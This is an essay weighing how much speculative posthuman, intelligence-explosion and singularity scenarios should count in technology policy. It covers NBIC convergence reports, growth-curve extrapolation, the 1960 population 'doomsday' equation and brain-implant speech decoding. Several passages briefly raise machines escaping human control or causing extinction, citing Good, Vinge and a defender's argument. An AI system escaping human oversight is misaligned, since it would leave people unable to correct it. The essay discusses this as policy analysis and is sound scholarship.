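# Whether speculative posthuman and unbounded-intelligence scenarios should carry weight in decisions about technology

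## The scenarios, the technologies and the decisions at issue

Debates about research policy and ethics have for decades included two speculative scenarios, both describing developments that do not exist and may never exist. In one, technical change turns some descendants of present humans into beings that are no longer human. In the other, machines learn to improve machines, and their intelligence grows until it far exceeds human intelligence. Governments, funding bodies, regulators and ethicists must decide how much either scenario should influence what they do now. Critics argue that the scenarios are based on striking trends in particular fields, and that such trends do not guarantee a break in human life as a whole. Defenders reply that a scenario can matter to a decision even if it is not guaranteed to happen.

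### The NBIC technologies

Much of the policy debate developed around four fields: nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of large molecules; biotechnology; information technology; and cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and computer scientists. Writers who expect these fields to merge, or at least to speed one another up, call them the NBIC technologies, after their initials. The idea took its present form at a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce in December 2001. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the Foundation edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002).

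Alfred Nordmann (2004) reprinted excerpts from it for European readers in *Converging Technologies*. In these excerpts, the contributors foresaw fast connections between brains and machines that would transform factory work, control cars and "ensure military superiority". They also expected control over the genetics of humans, animals and crops, with wide agreement on the ethics forming along the way. One passage proposed a new sense, the "Giant UpLoad Process" or GULP, that would let a person "take a book and gulp it down" and have its contents ready for reasoning.

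In a later volume, *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, the editors Bainbridge and Roco (2006) explained why they expected convergence. They pointed out that very different things have similar dimensions in the range from 1 to 100 nanometres. A DNA molecule is about 3 nanometres wide, some transistors of the time were 50, and the vesicles that store the brain's chemical messengers fall in the same range. Tools and concepts from one field should therefore work in another. From this they concluded that older mergers such as biochemistry were "local convergences" that would "pale in comparison" with a global convergence in the coming decades, which would amount to "a major phase change in the nature of science and technology". A shared scale does make it easier for a chemist and a chip designer to use the same microscope, but it doesn't establish how quickly the fields would merge or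 what would happen to society if they did. Bainbridge and Roco nevertheless treated the main point as settled. They wrote that participants at the first conference had asked whether visionary NBIC work would have an impact, and that at later meetings the question became "how and when".

The European Commission responded by setting up its own 25-member expert group in December 2003. Kristine Bruland chaired it, the philosopher Nordmann was rapporteur, and it reported in July 2004. The group defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". On this definition, convergence has no direction of its own, so somebody has to choose the goal. The Americans had chosen to improve human performance. Nordmann and colleagues listed other goals, including treating obesity, processing natural language and, at a Norwegian researcher's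 suggestion, better waters for salmon. They advised Europe to favour engineering *for* the mind and body, such as better tools for finding information, over engineering *of* the mind and body, such as implants that add to mental capacities.

They also told a short science-fiction story to counter the enthusiasts. Brain implants that give access to expert databases reach the market after successful tests on animals and military volunteers. Five per cent of the implants never work, and another five per cent of users lose access within three months. Half of the remaining users have to stop what they are doing and concentrate to retrieve anything. A few suffer brain damage or go mad. A voice-operated wristband has offered the same services for years, and the implants fail as a product. The percentages are invented, so the story is no evidence about real implants. It serves to separate the assumption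 that a device is feasible from the assumption that everyone will want it, which visionaries and their opponents both tended to treat as one.

The European group was cautious about particular visions, but its members said converging technologies were certain to shape daily life in Europe, and they wanted public money for them. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on CONTECS, a later EU research project, people came to see the group's approach as the official EU position, although some Commission staff kept promoting largely unconnected ideas.

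### Posthuman successors and self-improving machines

In these debates, a posthuman is a descendant of present humans, biological or artificial, that has ceased to be human through technical change. The definition follows David Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), which gave the name "speculative posthumanism" to the claim that such descendants are possible. They could include genetically altered children, synthetic organisms, artificial intelligences or minds copied from brains into computers. Roden thinks NBIC research might produce forms of life so alien that people could not evaluate them in advance.

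The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "posthuman" differently from Roden. For Bostrom, a posthuman has at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan or cognition, far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. A woman who stayed healthy for five hundred years would qualify, yet she might remain human in every respect that concerns Roden. Roden cites the Borg of *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose members have lost most of their capacity for individual thought and action. The Borg could count as posthuman for Roden, although nobody would describe what happened to its members as flourishing.

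The idea of self-improving machines dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers have found that condition more troubling than Good did.

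In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

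An intelligence explosion differs from the singularity, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth of machine intelligence as improved machines make further improvements. The singularity hypothesis claims that accelerating growth leads to a radical discontinuity, after which basic features of human life, such as human control or human bodies and minds, no longer hold. An explosion might reach some limit and leave people in charge. Posthumans might emerge without an explosion, through generations of gradual genetic change. Roden therefore regards speculative posthumanism as the weaker and more plausible claim. It is also less informative, because it gives no date or probability.

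### Transhumanism

Both scenarios differ from transhumanism, the ethical position that people can and should use technology to alter human nature where this is likely to give most of them better lives. A person can be a transhumanist while expecting only modest changes, such as better memory or a longer healthy life. Speculative posthumanism makes no claim that the outcome would be good. The reviewer of Roden's book *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers this distinction one of the most important in the book. According to an essay on the book published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, speculative posthumanists share the transhumanists' fascination with modifying human beings, but accept that the results could overturn many of the values that people now hold.

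Predicting a scenario is different from approving of it, as Vinge shows. He thought the singularity was close to unavoidable, but when he asked how bad the period after it might be, he answered "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. The distinction has practical consequences. Nordmann reports that early responses to the American initiative raised alarms about transhumanist ambitions to turn humans into machines. Someone who shares that alarm has a reason to oppose the goal but no reason to think it unachievable, and an opponent who thought it achievable would have more cause for concern.

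### The decisions

The decisions at issue are mostly ordinary. Research councils and ministries choose which work to fund. Legislators and regulators permit a technology, delay it until some condition is met, or forbid it. Ethicists, advisory bodies and regulatory agencies choose what to study, and because few people do this work, studying mind uploading leaves them less time for other subjects.

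The European group's sixteen recommendations cover much of this range. They include more support for cognitive science, a permanent observatory to follow converging technologies as they develop, a wider mandate for the ethical review of research proposals, and a strict separation between military ambitions and European development. Accepting these four did not require believing that posthumans were coming.

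Vinge doubted that prohibition was a real option. He argued that the competitive advantage of automation is so great that a government that forbids an advance merely ensures that someone else gets it first. But he thought people would still have the freedom to "establish initial conditions", and so might make a dangerous development less dangerous.

### Four kinds of weight

A scenario can "carry weight" in decisions about technology in several ways. It may deserve *attention*, meaning that someone spends time thinking about it. It may deserve a substantial *probability* in planners' forecasts. It may deserve *resources*, meaning money and staff to bring the outcome about or prepare for it. Or it may justify *precaution*, meaning a safeguard, delay or ban adopted in case it comes true.

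The GULP sense is a convenient test case. Suppose a research council had come across the proposal in 2004. Paying a neuroscientist and a philosopher to think about it for a month would have been cheap and perhaps useful, because they would have had to ask what it is to know the contents of a book one has never read. The proposal therefore had a fair claim to attention, but its probability within any normal planning period was very low. The cochlear and retinal implants that its proposer found promising deliver sound and light to the nervous system, which is far short of delivering understanding. A large development budget would have been hard to defend. A precautionary ban on brain implants would have done harm, since researchers at Lund University were then developing an artificial hand for patients to control through electrodes in their muscles or chips in their nervous systems.

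Much of the disagreement over speculative scenarios comes from confusing these meanings. Readers take a scenario to be likely when an author has shown only that it is interesting, or conclude that no one should study it when a critic has shown only that it is unlikely.

### The two positions

The critic's central claim is that no collection of local trends guarantees a global tendency, let alone a radical discontinuity. A local trend is a measured change in one quantity, in one field, over a stated period, such as the number of transistors on a chip. A global tendency is a direction of change in technology or society as a whole that is expected to persist. The criticism applies to Bainbridge and Roco, who announced a global convergence on the strength of developments in four fields, and to Vinge, who wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Many critics also object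 to how ethicists treat such scenarios. Nordmann later objected that ethicists treat "if this became possible" as though it were "this is coming". *Against nanoethics*, a commentary on his argument, says this habit gives "a false impression of inevitability". Armin Grunwald quotes the related charge that futuristic ethics flourishes at the expense of less dramatic developments that matter more.

The defender can concede the point about guarantees, since people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The defender must show that a break is probable enough, or grave enough, to change what a sensible person would decide. Good made an early calculation of this kind, partly as a joke. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much (a "megakeynes"), and guessed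 that funders would provide no more than about a thousandth of one keynes. On those figures, funders would risk £100 million for a possible £100,000 million million, so the project breaks even if its chance of success is one in a billion. Yet Good also remarked that, although the machine's value would be enormous, "the sign is uncertain". This seriously undermines the calculation, because if the sign is negative, the same arithmetic is a reason to spend the money on preventing the machine.

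Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Someone may agree that no trend in computing guarantees a singularity and still think that a few researchers should study the possibility. But neither position is enough to settle a decision. Hardly anything officials plan for is guaranteed, so critics need a stronger reason for officials to disregard a scenario. Defenders also have to show more than that nobody has ruled the scenario out, because the same is true of countless outcomes, many of which would call for opposite policies.

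## What a local trend can and cannot show about the whole

Anyone who argues, as Vinge did, from measured changes in particular fields to a radical discontinuity needs four premises:

1. The trend persists.
2. It carries over to other fields.
3. The fields reinforce one another.
4. The result is large enough to be a break.

Even an argument limited to machine intelligence has to extend a trend from one field to another, because a faster chip does not by itself make a machine more intelligent. Each premise in the argument can fail separately, and a good reason to accept one is rarely a reason to accept the next.

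### Three growth curves

Whether a trend persists depends partly on the kind of growth, and three kinds matter here. In the table, x is the growing quantity, t is time, x₀ is the value of x at time zero, and r and a are constants.

| Curve | Rate of change | Value at time t | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = r·x | x = x₀·e^(rt) | Grows without limit, but is finite at every date |
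| Logistic | dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/L) | x = L / (1 + A·e^(−rt)), where A = (L − x₀)/x₀ | Levels off at the ceiling L |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = a·x² | x = 1 / (a·(T − t)), where T = 1/(a·x₀) | Becomes infinite at the date T |

An exponential quantity always takes the same time to double. A hyperbolic quantity doubles in half the time left before it becomes infinite, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much the choice of curve matters. A quantity that grows exponentially at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty years. In a hyperbolic model of machine intelligence that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within eighteen months, and then becomes infinite.

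The logistic curve causes the most trouble for forecasters, because it starts out almost exactly like an exponential. While x is tiny compared with L, the logistic curve follows the exponential E = (L/A)·e^(rt). Substituting E into the logistic formula gives x = L·E/(E + L), which rearranges to

x = E·(1 − x/L)

The logistic value is therefore the exponential value multiplied by (1 − x/L). When x has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, it is only 5 per cent below the exponential, and its growth rate is 5 per cent lower, for example 1.9 per cent a year instead of 2. Ordinary measurement errors easily hide a gap of that size. But if the quantity has been doubling every two years, the exponential will reach L about eight and a half years later, when the logistic curve will have reached only half of L. Someone with only the early data and no independent knowledge of L cannot tell which curve the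 quantity is following.

### The population equation of 1960

The best-known example of a trend that seemed to lead to infinity is human population growth. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation in *Science* under which the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. That assumption produces a logistic curve, and it works reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different, because people communicate and can form coalitions against nature. A larger population would then be better at keeping its members alive, and its growth rate would rise with its size. Writing N for the population, they assumed

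dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

and obtained

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was t₀ = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. Since k is so close to 1, the growth is almost exactly hyperbolic, and the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve, a scatter larger than the 5 per cent gap in the logistic example.

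The figure 2026.87 means mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

For the start of 1960, the equation gives a population of 1.79 × 10¹¹ / 66.87^0.99, or 2.79 billion, when the actual figure was roughly 3 billion. For the start of 2020, it gives 1.79 × 10¹¹ / 6.87^0.99, or 26.6 billion, when the actual figure was just under 8 billion. For the start of 2024, it gives 63 billion.

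The equation's predictions held up for about three decades, so it was not foolish from the start. Umpleby lists follow-up papers in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to decline at about that time. Few of the trends that writers cite in favour of a singularity have two thousand years of data, a proposed mechanism, and thirty years of successful prediction after publication, as this equation did.

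As a test, von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. But these shrinking margins assume that the curve continues, so they are not evidence that it does. When the researchers ran the equation backwards, they found that the human population would have consisted of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

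The equation failed because it required population growth to keep speeding up, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to about 14 per cent in 2020, by which time actual growth had fallen to about 1 per cent. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but not of the whole article, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would bring the average family down to slightly more than two children. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never expected the disaster and meant the paper as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves.

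Population forecasts have since moved a long way in the other direction. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

Some economists expect the population to peak much sooner. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) attributes falling fertility to modern conditions that make childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility may have dropped below replacement level in 2026. Their model projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, as Red Star News (红星新闻) reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*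 (2026). The two forecasts put the peak about thirty years apart, even though demographers have far better data than anyone has on the progress of technology as a whole.

A forecaster who claims that a trend will persist needs to know what drives it and whether that driver will last. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) gives global warming as an example of a trend that people examined properly. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the warming was real, or at least highly plausible, and its continuation did not depend on a scientific breakthrough or an entirely new capability. They could then ask what might slow it down.

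### Moore's law as an industry's plan

The trend that writers on the singularity cite most often is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months as manufacturers fit more transistors onto a chip. It has lasted for decades, partly because people worked to sustain it. Nordmann (2008) points out in *Singular Simplicity*, an essay for engineers, that the semiconductor industry adopted the law as its road map and spent vast sums on research to meet it. A company that expects its rivals to double their performance in two years has a strong reason to do the same. In the earlier article, Nordmann calls the law "self-fulfillingly true".

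Moore's law is evidence that an industry with a shared target, growing sales and a known way of making its product smaller can keep up exponential improvement for a long time. That is a reason to expect the trend to persist while those conditions last. But the trend partly reflects what chip companies chose to pay for, and Thorstad notes that they kept it going only by devoting far more labour and capital to research. The industry's plan could not remove physical limits, and according to Nordmann its own researchers never claimed that it could.

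Nordmann's main complaint is that believers in the singularity extend Moore's law first into the indefinite future and then to nanotechnology, biotechnology and cognitive science. The first extension is somewhat circular. Chip makers were nervous about whether nanotechnology could keep Moore's law going, while the believers assumed it would and then used Moore's law to predict the progress of nanotechnology. Nordmann found the same habit in a forecast, based on early gains, that brain–computer communication would reach the speed of speech by 2020.

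Nordmann's example of the "lab on a chip" shows why a trend may not carry over. These devices greatly increased the number of measurements a laboratory can make from one drop of blood, but that number could double every year without a comparable improvement in diagnosis. A measurement helps a patient only if somebody knows what it means, and that knowledge has to come from pathology, physiology and the study of whole biological systems. Nordmann writes that doctors "already have more physiological information than they can profitably use". Visionaries nevertheless expected a second Moore's law to transform diagnosis, and ethicists began to worry about doctors who would routinely tell patients of future diseases that nobody could treat.

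There is reason to expect progress in computing to speed up other sciences somewhat, because nearly all of them use it. Cheaper calculation helps geneticists even if genetics has no equivalent of Moore's law. How much it helps depends on what else the work requires. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including two years of computation. Infinitely fast computers would cut the total to eight years, and any further reduction would require faster laboratory work or trials. Anyone who applies the chip industry's growth rate to another field should therefore be able to explain what limits progress in that field and why better computing would remove that limit.

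### Whether the fields speed one another up

Advocates of convergence expected progress in computing to spread to other fields and then feed back into computing. Better biology would improve computing, which would improve biology again. Such a loop could produce hyperbolic growth, since each gain would raise the rate of further gains.

In *1960*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) interprets the von Foerster equation as a sign of feedback between population and technology. More people produced more inventions, which allowed the world to support more people. If that is right, very different parts of human life reinforced each other for most of recorded history, and this is the best reason to think that the NBIC fields could do the same. Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence might restore the loop, because it could turn money into researchers without waiting for people to be born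 and educated. The introduction to the essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) carries the label "very speculative".

The same history shows that a loop can fail when one link breaks. Inventions continued after 1960 and the world could feed more people than before, but the acceleration ended because parents stopped turning the extra wealth into larger families. The hoped-for loop among the NBIC fields has many links, and several run through slow institutions such as hospitals and regulatory agencies.

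It is also hard to find anyone who can judge the whole loop. Nordmann observes that experts are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own disciplines but have to take much on trust when they work with people from other fields. An electronics engineer relies on a physiologist's account of the body, and the physiologist relies on the engineer's account of chips. Both hope that the combination will make their own contribution more valuable. In Nordmann's words, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". The fields may still reinforce one another, but this reliance on trust means that a report with dozens of expert contributors may contain no independent assessment of the claim that their fields will combine, which is the claim that matters most for a global tendency.

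Nordmann also denies that technology as a whole has been accelerating. He compares his own life, from 1956, with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. He saw computing transform daily life, the contraceptive pill change the culture, and a Moon landing "with little to come of it". The comparison is a useful corrective to charts that treat economic output as a measure of technical progress. However, it is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the result depends on which inventions are included and how much each one counts. People who believe in general acceleration have the same difficulty, because progress as a whole has no agreed measure comparable to a count of transistors.

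### How large a break has to be

A trend that persists, spreads and feeds on itself might still produce a large change that leaves the basic features of human life in place. The world's population has more than doubled since 1960, with enormous effects on cities, farming and wildlife, but people still have human bodies and minds and still run their own affairs.

Thorstad collects estimates of what a singularity would require. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a general intelligence a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Growth would have to persist much longer to reach these thresholds, because a few years of rapid growth would not be enough. Thorstad also asks what such multiples of intelligence mean, a question that doesn't arise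 when counting people or transistors.

A defender can answer that these thresholds are too high. The loss of human control would be enough for a radical discontinuity, and people might lose control to machines that are only moderately more capable than they are, or merely faster and more numerous. A small cause can also have a large effect, as when a slight rise in temperature melts ice that is already close to its melting point. This is the best reason to think that the result could be large enough, but it requires the defender to say where the threshold lies and what would happen there, neither of which can be read from a growth curve.

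A curve that rises to infinity is no better guide to the whole. The 1960 equation predicted an infinite population, which is impossible, so it had to fail before its final date. A mathematical singularity marks the point by which a model must have stopped working, but it gives no information about what will happen instead. In this case it could have been a catastrophe, but it turned out to be an ageing population and half-empty schools.

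### What the sceptic still has to show

This supports the critic's claim that local trends do not guarantee a radical discontinuity, but it does not show that one is improbable. If, for illustration, each of the four premises has a probability of 0.9 given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If each has a probability of 0.5, the result is about 6 per cent. A government would plan very differently for these two probabilities, though neither makes a discontinuity certain. Both figures are minimums, since a discontinuity could also come about in a way that doesn't depend on the four premises.

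Thorstad argues that sustained growth on the scale required is rare, so it starts with a low probability and those who predict it owe strong evidence. He therefore does not make the mistake of calling such growth improbable merely because it is not guaranteed. The population case supports him, as does the fact that research tends to get harder as a field matures. However, his argument applies to growth over many orders of magnitude and has less force against a break that requires only a modest advance.

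The logistic curve is also less helpful to sceptics than they sometimes assume. Every exponential may well level off, but the height of the ceiling matters. Suppose machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling a thousand times the human level. When it passes the human level, it will be only 0.1 per cent below the exponential. At a hundred times the human level, Loosemore and Goertzel's lower threshold, it will be 10 per cent below. Growth would eventually level off, as the sceptic predicted, but far too late to matter. Early data cannot rule out a ceiling this high any more than a low one, so a sceptic who relies on a ceiling needs some independent reason to think it is low.

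Nordmann quotes Bostrom's statement that to assume artificial intelligence is impossible, or thousands of years away, "seems at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". He objects that Bostrom has moved from a lack of certainty to equal probability, and he is right, because ignorance does not make two outcomes equally likely. But this objection does not refute Bostrom's other claim, that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption. A planner who leaves out such machines is also making a forecast and should have evidence for it.

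The expectation that human life will keep its basic features is also an extrapolation. It deserves more confidence than Moore's law because it rests on a much longer record. But human population growth also had a very long record, and the trend changed within a few decades.

Finally, a break can come without any smooth trend leading up to it. Nordmann cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who saw atomic weapons as a reversal in the relation between history and technology, because from then on humanity could cause its own extinction at any time. A military planner in 1935 who had charted the power of explosives over the previous fifty years would have found no sign of this. The evidence came from the laboratory, where physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and found within months that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that could split others. This was a specific reason to take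 the bomb seriously, although there was still no trend to extrapolate.

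## What became of the four technologies and of the forecasts about them

Many forecasts from the 2000s about the NBIC fields are now old enough to check. Their accuracy varied widely by field, and in some fields the doubters were less accurate than the enthusiasts.

### Cognitive science: from brain signals to speech

The forecast about communication between brains and computers is the easiest to test, because it included two measurements and a date. Nordmann found it in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–machine interfaces. In 2002, paralyzed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating hard. By 2006 they could send 40 bits a minute, which is five letters, or about one word. At "a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, the speed might approach that of natural speech by 2020.

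That date does not follow from the measurements. A twentyfold gain in four years means that the speed slightly more than doubled every year. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, 160 times the speed of 2006. At the same growth factor, the time needed was

t = 4 × ln 160 / ln 20 ≈ 6.8 years

so interfaces should have matched speech in late 2012, or in early 2013 if the spaces between words count as letters. By 2020 they should have reached about 36,000 words a minute. A straight line through the two measurements gives a very different result, about 22 letters a minute in 2020. The workshop's date fits neither calculation. Nordmann attacked the extrapolation but repeated the date, apparently without doing the sum, which would have helped his case: anyone who had done it could have declared the forecast a failure seven years early.

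*Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, a 2019 review, reported that most brain–computer interfaces still produced fewer than 20 letters a minute, roughly matching the straight-line forecast. The record was still 18 words a minute in 2023, set by a system that decoded imagined handwriting.

Before 2020, users of brain–computer interfaces mostly steered a cursor or clicked on letters, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Newer systems decode a person's attempts to speak. For *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett, Kunz and colleagues worked with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. She tried to say a sentence while tiny electrodes recorded activity in the part of her brain that controls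 the mouth and tongue. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated the probability of each speech sound. A language model then combined those estimates with the statistics of English to find the most likely words, which let her communicate at 62 words a minute.

A second team reported 78 words a minute in the same year, with a much smaller vocabulary, according to the review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues ran the longest trial so far, with a man who also has ALS (*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, 2026). In October 2026 the company Neuralink published a result from one participant's first week of use, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

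| Result | Words a minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| Second team, 2023 | 78 | 1,024 | 25.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, copying sentences aloud | 31 | 125,000 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, copying sentences silently | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% |

Speed trades off against accuracy, so the fastest result is not necessarily the best. Neuralink has not said what kind of task its participant performed, which makes its result hard to compare with the others.

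Figures from daily use are more informative than any of these tests. The man in the trial by Card and colleagues used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute and rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set up the equipment, which connects to his brain through wires in the skull. The company Paradromics (2026) has since announced that a woman with a fully implanted device used it to talk to her grandchildren by telephone. According to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), a team at the University of California, Davis, reported in November 2026 that it had turned brain signals directly into a voice, and a trained singer who had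 lost her own voice sang a scale.

Six years after the workshop's deadline, the best systems run at between a third and a half of the speed of conversation. Their speed rose from one word a minute in 2006 to 56 in 2026, an average growth of 22 per cent a year, whereas the earlier measurements implied 111 per cent. Growth was slow for more than a decade and then jumped when the method changed, and no one could have predicted the date of that jump by fitting a curve in 2006.

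Nordmann was right to reject the forecast, but he misjudged the obstacle. In his essay for engineers, he wrote that the "critical limit" was the great concentration required of the user, and he thought easing it would require far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes. Researchers overcame the limit without that knowledge by reading the commands the brain sends to the mouth. Once the man in the home trial could start the system without researchers, he used it for an average of nine and a half hours a day.

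The field also offers some support for the idea that the NBIC technologies speed one another up. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) attribute recent progress to better electrodes, to neural networks of the kind that also recognise ordinary speech, and to users who adapt to the decoder. Computing has therefore helped brain research a great deal, but speech implants have not so far improved computers, so the feedback loop that enthusiasts expected has not yet appeared.

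The American report of 2002 had instead hoped that healthy people would communicate faster than speech. Speech implants run at half the speed of speech, so nobody who can talk has a reason to accept brain surgery for one. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, the implants also send no signals back into the brain. The GULP sense would have had to send the brain the contents of a whole book.

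### Thought-reading and mental privacy

Nordmann's deeper objection to the workshop's forecast was that a thought may not exist inside one brain. A thought has meaning, he argued, and some of the more promising theories hold that meaning is shared, so that a thought exists "among the minds of many". If so, no trend in spelling devices leads to the reading of thoughts. He treated mental privacy as one of the worries that depend on an improbable "if". His examples included a November 2006 conference where lawyers and data-protection experts discussed whether brain images need legal protection because they capture a person's state of mind.

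The best evidence on this question comes from Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They recorded brain activity in four people with paralysis and found that imagining a word produces a weaker version of the activity that accompanies an attempt to say it. Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. The computer got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 26 to 54 per cent wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two participants tried.

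Those participants wanted the computer to understand them, but the team also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. Decoders could identify the arrows from activity in the speech area of her brain, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. When she had only one arrow to remember, or had to reproduce a shape made of lines, the decoders did no better than chance. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. When participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

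*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) treats the question of whether inner speech can be decoded as settled. That is fair for words that people say to themselves, but Nordmann's doubt still stands for thought that never takes the form of words. His dismissal of the privacy question now looks less justified, because the Stanford-led team behind the 2025 study found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech also picks up some inner speech. An implant might therefore reveal words that its user meant to keep private. To prevent this, the researchers tested a decoder trained to ignore inner speech, using a difference in brain activity that marks the intention to move, and a lock that blocks decoding until the user silently says a keyword.

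The danger is much narrower than the one philosophers imagined in 2006, that someone might tap a brain wirelessly without its owner's knowledge. Today's decoders need electrodes inside the skull and hours of cooperation from the user, so only a small number of patients are at risk. These patients also face a problem that would have been hard to foresee before the technology existed. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a language model can produce fluent text that the brain signals only weakly support, which leaves it unclear whether the words are the patient's or the model's. In the home trial, one sentence that the man rated as mostly correct described somebody "creating a video game for killer whales".

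### Nanotechnology: materials instead of molecular factories

The boldest forecast in nanotechnology was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build almost any product by putting molecules in place one at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. Nordmann cites the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, as arguing that if such manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, society had to prepare for an age of global abundance. Counted from 2007, that period begins in 2027, so the forecast has not yet failed, but nobody has built anything close to a general-purpose molecular factory. One of the nearest approaches is a molecule that David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described in 2013. A ring slides along a molecular track and joins three amino acids in a fixed order, taking hours over each one, while the ribosomes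 in living cells join several every second.

The commentary *Against nanoethics* records that Nordmann supported a call for a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. A committee of the US National Research Council considered the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and it asked for experiments. That answer still looks right twenty years later. Nordmann's distinction between what is physically possible and what engineers can build also applies here. Ribosomes prove that molecular assembly is possible, but they make proteins and don't show engineers how to build a machine that makes everything else.

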